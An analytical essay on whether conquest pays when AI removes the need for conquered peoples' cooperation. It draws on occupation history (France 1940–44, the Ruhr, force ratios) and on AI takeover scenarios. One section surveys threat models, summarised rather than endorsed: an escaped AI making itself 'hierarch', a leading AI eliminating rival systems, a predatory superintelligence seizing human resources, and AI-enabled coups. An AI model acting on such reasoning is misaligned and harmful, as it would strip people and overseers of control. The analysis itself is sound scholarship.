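# Whether conquest pays when conquerors no longer need the cooperation of conquered peoples

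## What a conqueror gains and what a conqueror pays

Conquest is taking territory, property or people by force and keeping control of them. Rulers practised it for most of recorded history, and many grew rich by it. Since before the First World War, economists, historians and political scientists have disputed whether a modern state can still profit this way. Much of the dispute is about whether conquered people will work and pay taxes under a foreign ruler, or strike, hide their goods and shoot at the garrison. A conqueror whose artificial intelligence (AI) systems could police the conquered people and also do their work would need far less from them, and some writers infer that conquest would then be more profitable than trade.

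### Conquest and coercion

*Blood and robots* (Gartzke, 2019), a study of how remotely piloted weapons change the politics of violence, uses a mugging to distinguish coercion from conquest. A mugger who demands money is practising coercion, even if he hurts the victim, as long as the victim still decides whether to hand it over. If he instead knocks the victim unconscious and goes through his pockets, he is practising conquest, because he no longer needs the victim to decide anything.

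The two suit different aims. An invader can take land, ore and machinery without anyone's consent. It can even take land without the people on it, by expelling or killing them, and raiders can carry off goods or slaves without holding any ground. But a change of policy needs at least the grudging consent of whoever makes the policy. Gartzke points to the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, which wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces but did not get his army out of Kuwait. As long as the coalition relied on bombing, Saddam could still decide whether to withdraw.

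Conquest becomes harder to distinguish from coercion and trade once the fighting ends and the conqueror has to hold and govern the territory. An occupier that holds the land controls its coal seams, but until now it has needed miners to extract the coal, and miners can choose how hard they work. The occupier must threaten or pay them, so occupation involves a good deal of coercion and even some trade. Similarly, a mugger can take a wallet from an unconscious victim but cannot get a bank code. A country's value to a conqueror therefore depends heavily on how much of its wealth can be taken without its people's cooperation. Automated production, which needs little or no human labour, would increase that share.

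### The conqueror's account

A conqueror's gains and losses fit into one sum:

net gain = V − F − O − P − T

V is the value taken, which includes what the conqueror seizes at the start and extraction, the share of the conquered society's output or resources that the conqueror takes afterward. F is the cost of fighting: lives, weapons, wrecked property (some of which the conqueror had hoped to keep) and the opportunity cost, which is what the people and machines used for conquest would have produced in civilian work. O is the occupation cost, the recurring cost of holding and governing the territory after the fighting. P is the loss from punishment, such as sanctions, retaliation or a hostile alliance, and T is the loss from reduced trade.

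As a hypothetical example, suppose a country produces 100 a year and a conqueror can take 30 of it. The occupation costs 12 a year, and sanctions and lost trade cost another 8, so the conqueror gains 10 a year. If the war cost 90, the conquest breaks even after nine years. If the population resists, output falls to 80, the conqueror can take only a fifth of that, or 16, and a larger garrison raises the cost of occupation to 18. With sanctions and lost trade still costing 8, the conqueror loses 10 a year for as long as it stays, on top of the same 90 for the war.

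Two of the five items, V and O, depend on the cooperation of the conquered. V depends on their labour, their skill and their knowledge of where the wealth is, unless the conqueror can exploit the prize without them. O depends on collaboration, meaning the work, administration or information that conquered people supply, willingly or under pressure. A local policeman already knows the language and the streets, and a good informer saves many patrols. F depends more on the victim's army and its will to fight, and P and T depend mostly on outsiders. A technology that made conquered people unnecessary would therefore mainly affect V and O, though the other three might change for other reasons.

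A conqueror may care less about income than about removing a rival that could attack it later. This security belongs under V, but nobody has a good way to measure its value, and it could outweigh everything else in the sum when the conqueror's aim is to reduce the number of powers.

### From Angell to Liberman

The English journalist Norman Angell made the best-known case against conquest in *The Great Illusion*, published in the years before the First World War. He argued that the conqueror of a modern economy has to leave its wealth with the people who live there, and so gains nothing. In his view, no ordinary German became a pfennig richer when Germany annexed Schleswig-Holstein and Alsace. He reasoned that trade needs natural wealth and a population able to work it, so an invader who destroyed the population would destroy a market of its own. Confiscation would shake the credit on which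 finance in every capital relied, and the damage to the invader would exceed the value of what it took. Annexed merchants would go on competing with the conqueror's merchants, now from inside the customs border. As a rough sign that investors understood this, Angell noted that the three per cent bonds of weak Belgium stood at 96 and those of powerful Germany at 82.

The bond prices are weak evidence because investors also consider a government's debts and its spending on arms. A larger problem is that the thesis covers only gains to ordinary citizens. A government that wants steel and foreign currency for its next war can profit from a conquest that leaves its citizens no richer.

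In *Capitalism at War*, Harrison (2012) judges Angell partly right. Twentieth-century wars were more expensive than earlier ones, but the losses from being unprepared or not fighting grew even faster, and the major industrial economies sustained the expense for years without collapsing. Later scholars mostly reached Angell's conclusion through a different argument, the "quagmire" view that Brooks (1999) describes in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*. On this view, modern nationalism leads conquered people to rebel, strike and work slowly until the occupation costs as much as it yields. In *The Spoils of Conquest*, Liberman (1993) replied that ruthless invaders can exploit industrial societies by repressing opposition and forcing people to collaborate, and tested this claim against five twentieth-century occupations.

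Liberman's claim that conquest pays is narrower than it sounds. Brooks explains that Liberman's balance sheets leave out the cost of the war and sanctions by outside states, as well as the strategic benefits of holding territory and neutralising a hostile neighbour. In the terms of the sum above, Liberman is roughly testing whether V exceeds O. He concedes that conquest typically does not pay once the cost of seizing territory and the reactions of rivals are counted.

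Both camps assumed that a conqueror needed the people it conquered. Angell thought an invader needed them as producers and customers. The quagmire theorists thought it too expensive to force them to work and obey, while Liberman thought a conqueror could do so with enough brutality.

### Conquerors in a multipolar AI world

A multipolar AI world is one in which several states, factions or AI systems hold comparable advanced AI. The opposite extreme is a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) describes in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. Consolidating a multipolar world means moving it towards a singleton, whether by conquest, treaty or merger.

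Writers disagree about who the poles would be. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay, defines them as nations and counts the world as multipolar if no nation has a decisive strategic advantage at any time through at least the end of the century. Such an advantage would let one country disable the others' militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, with minimal retaliation. The essay's multipolar stories depend largely on bargains. In one, the nuclear powers agree to move all frontier AI development into a single inspected complex. In another, they catch a rival racing in secret and force it to join a multinational project.

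Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, treat the AI systems themselves as the poles and ask when the first of them would eliminate the rest. Their simplest model compares three lengths of time: how long the leading system needs to prepare an attack (AT), how long a follower needs to prepare a defence (DT), and how far the follower lags behind (LT). A single system ends up in control whenever

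AT < LT + DT

because the attack is then ready before the defence. With an average lag of 60 units of time, an attack that takes about 6 and a defence that takes about 3, one winner is close to certain. Cut the lag to 15 and stretch the attack to 30, and the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent. How quickly the systems gained their powers drops out of the comparison, since the model gives leader and follower the same takeoff time. The model is useful for showing when a first strike could succeed. It takes the motive for granted, however: the leader attacks as soon as it can, because rivals might obstruct its plans, and nothing in the inequality compares the gains from attacking with the gains from a deal.

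The conqueror could be any of several kinds of actor, each with different gains and losses. The familiar kind is a state. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could replace the present anarchy among states with a hierarchy. They also report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and that other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If these skeptics are right, F stays enormous between nuclear powers however easy occupation becomes.

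A faction starts with a harder problem because it has to subdue its own country first. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* considers how heads of state, military officials or leaders of AI companies might seize power with a workforce of AI systems loyal to them alone. Dictators so far have had to rely on other people to run the state. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a dictator would no longer need them if obedient AI could perform the state's key functions. This would lower a faction's occupation cost at home before it affected any foreign war.

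The third candidate is an AI system acting for itself. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models such a system as a predator with no concern for human welfare. The AI wants zinc that people own, and it can buy or steal it. It gains most from unpunished theft, less from trade and least from punished theft, so it trades if people can credibly punish it. Thompson then removes the punishment and finds that other restraints remain. People may be able to flee to a rival AI that takes less. If they cannot flee, a patient AI still takes only part of what they make, because taking more would shrink its future takings. If the AI has no lasting stake in them, they can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, and the AI does better by paying in advance. These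 restraints all depend on the AI wanting something people produce. If it does not, V no longer depends on keeping people productive or keeping them at all.

### An argument in three steps

The case for a return of conquest runs as follows.

1. Occupation cost, resistance and the need for local labour have limited what conquerors could gain.
2. Automated policing (surveillance, patrol and enforcement done mainly by software and machines) and automated production remove those limits.
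3. Conquest then becomes a cheaper way than bargaining to consolidate a multipolar AI world.

The first step has historical support. Occupation takes a lot of labour, and Gartzke counts this among the things that appear to have ended European colonialism, noting that heavy bombers and submarines are poorly suited to controlling crowds. Powerful states found it more efficient to let local strongmen govern.

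The second step rests mostly on conjecture about machines that nobody has yet used to hold a conquered country. Gartzke suggests that automated ground systems could do the routine work of an occupation, such as patrolling, for much less than reliable human troops, and that this may revive occupation, particularly where the conqueror also wants to plunder resources or deny them to competitors. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that if labour's share of income shrank greatly, most income would come from capital and land. *AGI and war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people are now the most valuable part of an economy and are hard to steal because they are hard to control. In its example, the United States might easily overrun Mexico, but it would gain little that trade does not already bring, and it would ruin a trading partner. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do most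 human work, would make labour cheap and resources expensive, so the winner of a war could take the land and minerals and run copies of its own AI there in place of the population.

The essay concludes from this that the choice between war and trade changes completely, but that conclusion is premature. It assumes that the war is already won, and its example pits a very strong country against a much weaker one. In a multipolar AI world, the victim would have comparable AI to fight with. Even against a weak victim, the third step does not follow from the first two. If automated policing cut the cost of occupying the country that produces 100 a year from 12 to 2, the conqueror would clear 20 a year instead of 10, while the conquered would still lose 30. A yearly tribute of 25 would leave both sides better off, even before counting the cost of the war, provided that outsiders do not punish the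 threat as they would an invasion. Cheaper conquest may therefore only increase the tribute that strong countries can extract from weak ones.

Explaining why an easy conquest would actually happen requires a theory of bargaining that shows why two sides would fail to reach a settlement they both prefer to war. Gartzke sets out the standard explanations. The two sides may disagree about who would win, and neither can settle the question by asking the other, since each has reason to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal that both would like fails because one of them could not be held to it later. A country that grows stronger after signing can demand better terms, and a rival that expects this may prefer to fight now.

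## What conquerors have extracted from industrial societies

Historical cases partly show whether an occupier can take more from an industrial country than it spends on holding it. Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) covers five: Germany in Belgium and Luxembourg (1914–18), France and Belgium in Germany's Ruhr and Rhineland (1923–24), Japan in East Asia (1910–45), Germany in Western Europe (1940–44) and the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe (1945–89). Brooks notes that even Liberman found no significant profit in wartime Belgium or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and that Liberman blamed both failures on conquerors who were not ruthless enough.

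### Why people work for an occupier

Liberman argues that repression makes resistance hopeless for the individual, while wages and food make work the better choice. In his account, the amount of resistance depends less on national feeling than on how brutally the occupier punishes it. A machinist in an occupied city who refuses to work, for example, loses his wage and ration card, and the police may arrest him. The occupier loses only one machinist's output, which does not by itself end the occupation. If every machinist refused at once, the occupier might have to give way, but anyone who tries to organise that is likely to end up in a camp. So each of them goes to work, however much they all hate the regime.

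Liberman thinks an educated, urban population is easier to rule this way than a peasant one. A peasant can live off his own land and hide some of the grain, but a city worker has to buy food, so an occupier that controls jobs and rations can make him choose between working and starving. Modern transport and communications also help the police reach and punish resisters, and a rich economy has more to take.

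Times Higher Education's *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a critical review by the international-relations scholar Alex Danchev, quotes the book's finding that West Europeans contributed far more per person to the Nazi war economy than Poles, Ukrainians, Russians or Greeks did. This supports the claim about rich societies but is hard to reconcile with the claim about ruthlessness, because Germany exploited the conquered Slavic states more ruthlessly than France, having marked them for eradication (The Wilson Quarterly, 2008). The poverty of the East explains part of the difference in contributions. Another possible reason is that threats make people work only if they expect to live when they comply.

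### Belgium and the Ruhr

In Belgium during the First World War, Germany demanded monthly payments and in late 1916 began deporting workers to make them serve its war economy. It stopped the deportations within months, amid protests from abroad. This fits Liberman's view that invaders who feel moral, international or economic constraints meet mass opposition and fail to break it. But German troops had shot thousands of Belgian civilians in August 1914, so "ruthless" here has to mean steady pressure on workers rather than a willingness to kill. There is some risk of judging how ruthless an occupier was by how much it extracted.

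The Ruhr occupation began as debt collection. Germany owed France and its allies coal as reparations for the war, and *The Myths of Reparations* (Marks 1978) shows that it regularly fell short. Between January 1920 and January 1922 it delivered about 37.6 million of the 53.2 million tons due, and in January 1923 it fell short for the thirty-fourth time in thirty-six months. On 11 January 1923, French, Belgian and Italian engineers entered the Ruhr with only small contingents of troops to get the coal themselves.

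The German government ordered the people of the Ruhr to stop working. According to the textbook *A History of World Societies*, France sealed off the Ruhr and the Rhineland from the rest of Germany and restricted the food it let in. The strike lasted until September, and Marks writes that it turned the occupation into a major military operation. France paid for a larger garrison and got less coal.

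The strikers had advantages that French workers would lack in 1942. Their own government still sat in Berlin, ordered the strike and paid them, largely with newly printed money. RealClearHistory's *Ruhr Occupation Sped Weimar Demise* (2017) reports the historian Fischer's view that the campaign showed how widely Germans accepted the young Weimar Republic. Once Berlin called off the strike, the mine owners contracted to deliver coal. This is consistent with Liberman's argument, since resistance lasted while Berlin organised it and paid the strikers. It also suggests that outside support mattered at least as much as French restraint.

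### Western Europe under German rule

Germany extracted far more after 1940. Scherner and White report in *Paying for Hitler's War* that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany. Denmark, where Germany ruled more lightly, delivered about a tenth. By 1943 half of the French workforce was working for the German war effort. Money from abroad covered between a quarter and a third of Germany's war costs. The historian Götz Aly gives a much higher figure, claiming that plunder, first of German and Austrian Jews and then of the rest of Europe, paid for 70 per cent of the war. Tooze questions this claim in *solicitous dictatorship*.

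Germany used much the same methods everywhere. It requisitioned goods, charged countries for their own occupation, took workers, and ran up debts through clearing accounts, which had begun before the war as a way to trade without gold. A German firm that bought French machinery paid marks into a blocked account. The French central bank then paid the French manufacturer in newly created francs. As long as Germany bought more than it sold and never settled the difference, it got the machinery for nothing, while the new francs caused inflation in France.

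Many people profited under German occupation, at least for a time. Scherner and White note that Dutch industry boomed in the first years of the occupation and that Danish companies earned good profits, which Danes hushed up after the war. Such profits help explain why the Germans did not have to rely on repression alone. German control also had limits. Clandestine production in the Netherlands was about 20 to 25 per cent of farm output, though this did not greatly impede the occupiers.

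### What France paid, 1940–44

France is the best-documented case, and by Liberman's estimate it supplied about half of what Germany extracted from occupied Western Europe. The armistice of June 1940 left a French government in office at Vichy, and Germany required it to pay for the occupation. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) reconstructs the payments. Germany set the levy at 20 million marks a day and the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark. The levy alone came to 400 million francs a day, or 146 billion a year. That was about 35 per cent of France's 1940 output of 419 billion francs, and far more than the occupation cost. Hans Hemmen, who led the German economic delegation, told the French negotiators that the money would let the Germans buy the whole of France.

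The exchange rate was also a means of extraction. The economic historian Alan Milward calculated that it overvalued the mark by 50 per cent against the dollar rates of June 1940, so German buyers got about one and a half times as much for each mark as they would have at those rates. Because Germany set the levy in marks, the overvaluation also raised the amount owed in francs.

At first Germany could not spend the money as fast as it came in. It cut the levy to 300 million francs a day in May 1941, after French protests and an offer of French-owned shares in Polish and Balkan firms. Then the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, Germany mobilised its whole economy for a long war, and in December 1942 it raised the levy to 500 million. Occhino and colleagues give these yearly totals, which include trade credits as well as the levy:

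| Year | Paid to Germany (billion francs, rounded) | Official French output (billion francs) | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 (part) | 82 | 419 | 19% |
| 1941 | 144 | 392 | 37% |
| 1942 | 157 | 424 | 37% |
| 1943 | 274 | 493 | 55% |
| 1944 (part) | 206 | 739 | 28% |

The shares are somewhat too high, because official output leaves out a large black market. After adjustment for inflation, France paid a total of 479 billion francs, or 111 per cent of its output in 1939. This was far more than the indemnity that Prussia and its allies imposed on France in 1871, which came to 25 per cent of a year's output. After the First World War, experts expected the Allies to collect only part of Germany's reparations. That part came to 83 per cent of a year's output, and Germany defaulted on it.

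These sums exclude outright seizures. Milward valued the booty at 154 billion francs in 1938 prices, a little under a third of what France later paid. Germany took most of the booty in 1940, and a third of the total was military equipment. Most of Germany's gain therefore came from a working economy, which depended on French people to run it.

Germany left the French to raise the money. The Bank of France credited the German account with new francs, the Germans spent them on French goods, and the treasury tried to draw the francs back by selling bonds. French officials called this the *politique de circuit*. To keep money in this circuit, they froze wages, rationed goods, capped dividends, limited how far share prices could rise in a day and pressed the banks to lend to the state. Short-term government bonds rose from a third of the banks' portfolios in 1938 to 90 per cent by the end of 1943.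 Over the whole occupation, taxes covered about 30 per cent of state spending, and borrowing and new money covered the rest. By one estimate, wages rose 60 per cent by 1944 while official prices rose 150 per cent, so a day's pay bought over a third less.

Germany also took workers from France. In the autumn of 1943, about 650,000 French civilians and 740,000 prisoners of war were working in Germany, roughly a tenth of the French labour force. This interfered with the other kinds of extraction. Compulsory labour service drove many young Frenchmen into the resistance, and Albert Speer, the German munitions minister, saw that French factories could not produce more while they were losing workers, so he protected the workers in some of them from the labour draft.

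By then the French economy was declining. The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor* reports that Germany commandeered 92 per cent of France's oil and cut off 40 per cent of its coal, and that adults were down to 1,500 calories a day. Liberman attributes the fall in output to the shortage of raw materials, not to resistance. Occhino and colleagues also blame high taxes and the shock of defeat. Using a model of economic growth, they estimate that the payments were equivalent to a 16 per cent cut in French consumption for twenty years. The published version of their work, *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), calls its estimates a lower bound. The Wilson Quarterly reports their conclusion that Germany probably took about as much as a conqueror can get from a country whose government it leaves in place.

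### What four years cannot show

The occupation of France shows that an occupier can take a third or more of a modern country's output for several years, but not that it could do so for decades. Vichy covered much of the bill by issuing bonds and new money, which it could not have done indefinitely. Lending to the state crowded out lending to business, so French industry lacked the investment it would have needed in the long run. Some of the cooperation also depended on beliefs that a longer occupation would have tested, such as the belief that Germany would eventually repay its trade debts. The finance minister Pierre Cathala still maintained this in December 1943, when those debts stood at 118.8 billion francs.

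A longer occupation might also have favoured the conqueror. People in occupied Europe could hope for an Allied landing, and without that hope more of them might have given up. Liberman suggests that, without the Allies and with a loyal German army, occupied Europe "might still be working for the Nazis today." Evidence from 1940–44 cannot settle this, so the two long-lived empires in the sample are important evidence.

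Japan annexed Korea in 1910, seized Manchuria in 1931 and held both until 1945. In Liberman's account, a conqueror that rules for this long builds up the colony's economy and draws on its growing output, while a wartime occupier extracts as much as it can. The long-term method can fail if the colony is too poor to begin with or if the conqueror runs out of time. Japan's expansion into Southeast Asia brought on a war with the United States, whose industry was far larger than that of Japan and its empire combined, and Japan's defeat ended its gains from the colonies. The case is good evidence that a harsh regime can hold and develop a colony for a generation. It is weaker evidence about ruling a society that was already industrial, because Korea in 1910 was overwhelmingly agricultural.

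The Soviet empire is the only case from after 1945, and Brooks thinks it is the weakest for Liberman's thesis. Right after the war the Soviets took a great deal from East Germany but little from the other countries they occupied. Later, resources flowed the other way. A study by the research organisation RAND estimated that the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3 per cent of Soviet national output in 1980, with Eastern Europe accounting for 64 per cent of that cost. In 1988 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Ryzhkov, was shocked to read that the subsidy to the East European allies was 17 billion dollars a year.

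Liberman replies that the allies' own military spending was worth more to Moscow than the subsidies cost, and that the Soviets had to intervene in force only three times in over forty years. Brooks argues that interventions could equally have been rare because the large Soviet garrisons kept order or because the subsidies bought compliance. He also doubts that Polish, Czechoslovak or Hungarian troops would have fought well for a country that had crushed their own people. Brooks has the stronger argument, because the subsidies were an actual expense and the value of the armies depended on a war that never came. Liberman called his conclusion about the Soviets provisional until the archives opened.

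### Objections to the sample and the sum

More generally, Brooks objects that the five cases are a biased sample. A country enters the sample only if an invader has beaten it and secured it well enough to attempt extraction, which excludes the countries that fought hardest. France fell in six weeks. Britain in the Second World War, Vietnam from 1946 to 1975 and Afghanistan in the 1980s held out, and populations willing to make such sacrifices against an invader would probably have been hard to control under occupation too. Success in France is therefore weak evidence of what Germany could have extracted from a conquered Britain. The bias is hard to correct because the missing occupations never happened.

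Danchev objects that Liberman's accounting leaves out third parties, who he says are usually the reason conquerors fail. Liberman's own examples support this. Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914 brought Britain into the war, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe prompted a rival alliance and a ruinous arms race. Liberman still maintains that a surly vassal is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. If that is right, the prospect of fighting other strong states deters conquest far more than the stubbornness of the conquered does.

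### Wealth in people's heads

Everything Germany took from France came from an economy of farms, mines and factories. Many scholars have argued that conquerors cannot seize newer wealth, because it consists of what people know. Brooks traces this view through the economist Carl Kaysen, the political scientist Richard Rosecrance and several others, and finds most versions unsatisfying. These versions hold that the people control most of the wealth in a knowledge-based economy, and that nationalism will make them withhold it from a foreign ruler. This repeats the quagmire argument, and it fails if enough repression makes people work.

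Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, made a different argument around 1990. He said that high-technology economies need a free press, foreign travel, personal computers and photocopiers, which an occupier would have to ban because they also spread subversion. Liberman's answer, which has held up well, was that bar codes, miniature microphones, video cameras and computerised data banks are more useful for surveillance than for promoting freedom.

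A stronger argument, which Rosecrance stresses, is that people, unlike land, can leave. The most skilled often have the best chance of getting out. Brooks thinks a conqueror who strikes fast and closes the borders could keep most of them, but he adds three difficulties that remain even if everybody stays and nobody resists.

One obstacle to profiting from the conquest of an industrial society is that the conqueror cannot ship its wealth home. Invaders could once carry off grain and machinery, but advanced machines lose much of their use without the people trained to run them. The Soviets took some German scientists after 1945, but nobody can move a whole skilled workforce without ruining it.

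New products also need investors willing to risk their money for years, and investors hold back when they expect a ruler to confiscate the proceeds. The economist Mancur Olson argued that an outside invader is the least trustworthy ruler, since it usually plans for the short term and answers to nobody in the conquered country. The conqueror could invest its own capital, but only by taking it from projects at home.

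The last difficulty is supervising knowledge workers. A foreman can see whether a miner is digging, but he can't tell whether an engineer staring out of a window is shirking or working out a design. An occupier that suspects shirking will therefore watch knowledge workers more closely, which tends to reduce the innovation that makes their work valuable, and this loss compounds over many years.

These arguments are plausible, but they rest on deduction, since nobody has conquered a highly advanced economy since 1945. They also concern slow decline more than quick plunder. A conqueror who wants four years of output for a war, as Germany did, has little reason to care about innovation in the tenth year. The arguments all depend on the skill being in people, so they would be much weaker where machines could do the skilled work.

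### Production spread across borders

Brooks believes four changes have made conquest less rewarding. One is the shift to knowledge work, and the other three concern how multinational firms organise production.

Firms now spread production over many countries. In the past, the conqueror of a country with a car industry got nearly everything needed to build a car. Now, if the engine comes from one country, the body from another and the suspension from a third, the conqueror may get only a transmission plant. The conqueror can then build the missing factories, buy the missing parts or sell transmissions to the foreign carmaker. The first two options cost money that earlier conquerors did not have to spend, and the carmaker will soon look for a supplier less likely to be bombed or sanctioned. By 1989, trade within firms made up a third of United States exports and over 40 per cent of imports.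 It was heaviest in machinery, computing equipment, electronic components and transport equipment, all among the most useful industries in wartime. Money can be moved even faster than a carmaker can change suppliers. When Saddam Hussein's men searched the bank computers of Kuwait City in August 1990, they found that the money had already been wired out.

Occupied France faced an early form of this problem when its factories slowed down for lack of raw materials. Dispersal of production is therefore a matter of degree, and it protects a country only as long as the conqueror cannot take or replace the rest of the supply chain.

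Firms have also begun to develop new technology together. One survey of information technology and biotechnology counted an average of 6.5 new alliances between firms a year in the early 1970s and 271 a year in the mid-1980s. Most alliances joined companies in Western Europe, the United States and Japan. In 1992, IBM, Siemens and Toshiba teamed up to develop a memory chip that none of them wanted to pay for alone. A conqueror might therefore capture only part of a technology, and the foreign partners who hold the other parts would have good reason to end the alliance. The conqueror might also bomb a laboratory that its own companies depend on.

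The fourth change affects the desire to conquer more than the returns from conquest. Brooks observes that foreign direct investment, in which a company buys or builds businesses abroad, had become so easy by the 1990s that rich states could get most of what conquest offers without war or occupation. Global flows of this investment rose from about 60 billion dollars in 1985 to 315 billion in 1995. By 1989 American parent companies owned a quarter of Canada's 500 largest corporations, and Brooks saw no reason why the United States would want to conquer a country where its firms already controlled so much of value. Investment can substitute for conquest only while the host government lets foreigners buy businesses and respects their property. Powerful states have often sent troops when host governments did not do so. Brooks answers that firms with holdings in many countries can absorb trouble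 in any one of them, so their home governments have less reason to intervene.

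## Why occupiers have depended on local officials, informers and workers

Germany took a third or more of France's output with very few Germans running the country. In *Vichy France and the Jews* (1981), the historians Michael Marrus and Robert Paxton estimate that the German police in the occupied zone had at most about 3,000 men in mid-1942. French police did most of the policing, and French officials kept running the ministries, courts, town halls and tax offices. Germany ruled its other western conquests similarly. The Danish cabinet remained in office until August 1943, and senior civil servants in Belgium and the Netherlands kept running their departments after their ministers fled abroad.

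Britain held India with even fewer of its own people relative to the population. Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service, whose officers ran the districts, had about a thousand members, nearly all British, in a country of almost 300 million. About a fifth of those people lived under Indian princes who had accepted British supremacy. Some 70,000 British soldiers served in India, about one for every 4,000 inhabitants, along with roughly twice as many Indian soldiers.

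Occupations like these depended on conquered people for administration, information and labour. An occupier that loses any of these has to send its own people to do the work or go without.

### What happens when people stop cooperating

Local administration gives an occupier tax rolls, ration offices, courts and a police force that knows its districts. In July 1942, French police arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris in two days, using a card index the Paris police had compiled from a compulsory 1940 census. The Germans did not have the men to do this alone. In Denmark, the cabinet stopped governing in August 1943 after a wave of strikes, and when the Germans set out to arrest the Danish Jews that October, the Danish police did not help. About 7,000 people escaped to Sweden and the Germans caught fewer than 500. This was partly luck, since a German official leaked the date and Sweden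 was a short boat trip away. But Germany could do much less in Denmark once Danish officials stopped working for it, even though its military hold on the country was as strong as ever.

Indirect rule, or governing through existing local authorities, requires fewer soldiers and less spending on salaries. It also gives those authorities bargaining power, and they may change sides. In 1857 most of the Indian regiments in Britain's Bengal army mutinied or had to give up their weapons. Britain needed more than a year of fighting, reinforcements from home and thousands of new recruits from the Punjab to restore its rule. Afterward it kept about one British soldier in India for every two Indian ones, a much higher proportion than before, which made India more expensive to hold.

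An occupier needs information mainly to tell its enemies from everybody else. The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explains why in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). If soldiers know who planted a bomb, they can punish him and leave his neighbours alone, so the neighbours are safer if they obey. If they don't, they may burn the whole village. Obedience then protects nobody, and some villagers will join the guerrillas for safety. Villagers often know who is responsible, but they are unlikely to tell the soldiers unless they expect them to stay and protect them from revenge. Some also denounce innocent people to settle private quarrels, and foreigners have trouble spotting these lies.

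The war in Chechnya gives a rough idea of how much local knowledge helps. *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?* (2010), by another political scientist, Jason Lyall, compares village sweeps by Russian soldiers with similar sweeps by Chechens fighting on the Russian side. Insurgent attacks fell by about 40 per cent after the Chechen sweeps relative to the Russian ones. Lyall tentatively suggests that the Chechens had contacts who could identify insurgents, and that villagers took their threats more seriously. Kalyvas's argument doesn't hold everywhere, though. In an earlier study of the same war, Lyall found that attacks fell after Russian artillery shelled villages more or less at random.

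Labour is harder to withhold than information, because an occupier can see that a worker has stayed at home but may not be able to tell whether a villager who claims to have seen nothing is lying. When workers manage to strike together, the occupier has to replace them. During the Ruhr strike of 1923, France and Belgium brought in thousands of their own railwaymen to keep the trains running. An occupier can also put workers under guard, but guards cost money, and forced workers do as little as they can.

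### The rule of 20 per 1,000

Military planners usually measure the manpower an occupation needs by its force ratio, the number of occupying troops and police per 1,000 inhabitants. The best-known figures come from Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*. Planners had often counted soldiers per guerrilla instead, and assumed that ten or more soldiers would do for each one. Quinlivan thought this was a mistake, because most of the force has to protect and control ordinary people, whether or not there are many guerrillas. He collected figures from past operations, among them these:

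| Operation | Troops and police | Per 1,000 inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| American zone of Germany, police-style occupation planned in late 1945 | one constable per 450 Germans | 2.2 |
| United Nations mission in Cambodia, early 1990s | 20,000 | 2.2 |
| Indian campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab, early 1990s | 115,000 | 5.7 |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 6.6 |
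| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | 111,000 | 20 |
| Northern Ireland, for more than 25 years | 32,000 | 20 |

For comparison, the United States had about 2.3 police officers per 1,000 people at the time. Quinlivan called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and did not claim that 20 per 1,000 would win a war. Others turned the figure into a rule of thumb. The American counterinsurgency manual of 2006 rejected fixed ratios of soldiers to insurgents and recommended sizing forces by population instead, as the military historian Shawn Woodford recounts in the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency* (2016).

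To hold a country of 30 million people, a conqueror would need 600,000 troops and police at a ratio of 20 per 1,000 inhabitants. If the population were as docile as Germany's was in late 1945, 2.2 per 1,000 would be enough, or 66,000. The difference of more than half a million troops and police is a rough measure of what acquiescence is worth to an occupier.

The full cost is higher because soldiers have to go home. If a share *f* of the force is abroad at any time and each tour lasts *t* months, a soldier gets

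t × (1/f − 1)

months between tours. With six-month tours and a third of the force abroad, that is a year to rest and retrain. Keeping 600,000 people in the occupied country would then take an army of 1.8 million, more than all the active-duty armed forces of the United States. Giving soldiers two years between tours would take 3 million. Quinlivan concluded that many countries are simply too populous for outsiders to stabilise by force.

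Many of the people in his totals were locals, however, so even the standard figure for holding a hostile country includes a great deal of local help. In Malaya, about 71,000 of the 111,000 were police and special constables. The other 40,000 were regular troops, including the Malay Regiment, so Britain and the Commonwealth supplied at most about 7 of the 20 per 1,000. Another 210,000 people belonged to a part-time Home Guard, though not all had weapons. If the conqueror of the 30 million could recruit locals in the same proportion, it would need to send only about 216,000 of its own people at a time.

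The United States occupied Iraq with far fewer troops than Quinlivan's top figure of 20 per 1,000 people, which implied 500,000 for a population of 25 million. In February 2003 the American army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told senators that the occupation would take several hundred thousand troops. The deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, called this wildly off the mark. According to the historian Mockaitis, the Americans had fewer than 150,000 troops for 26 million people, or less than 6 per 1,000.

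The war also led to funding for larger studies, which the Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) summarises. Steven Goode (2009), using 42 conflicts, put the minimum at 2.8 soldiers per 1,000 residents, with more needed as violence rises. Analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses (2010) used 41 conflicts and counted only residents of the areas with fighting. They found a 50 to 60 per cent chance of success at 20 to 25 troops per 1,000 residents, and a chance above 75 per cent at more than 40 per 1,000. They got this result partly by counting indecisive outcomes as successes for the government.

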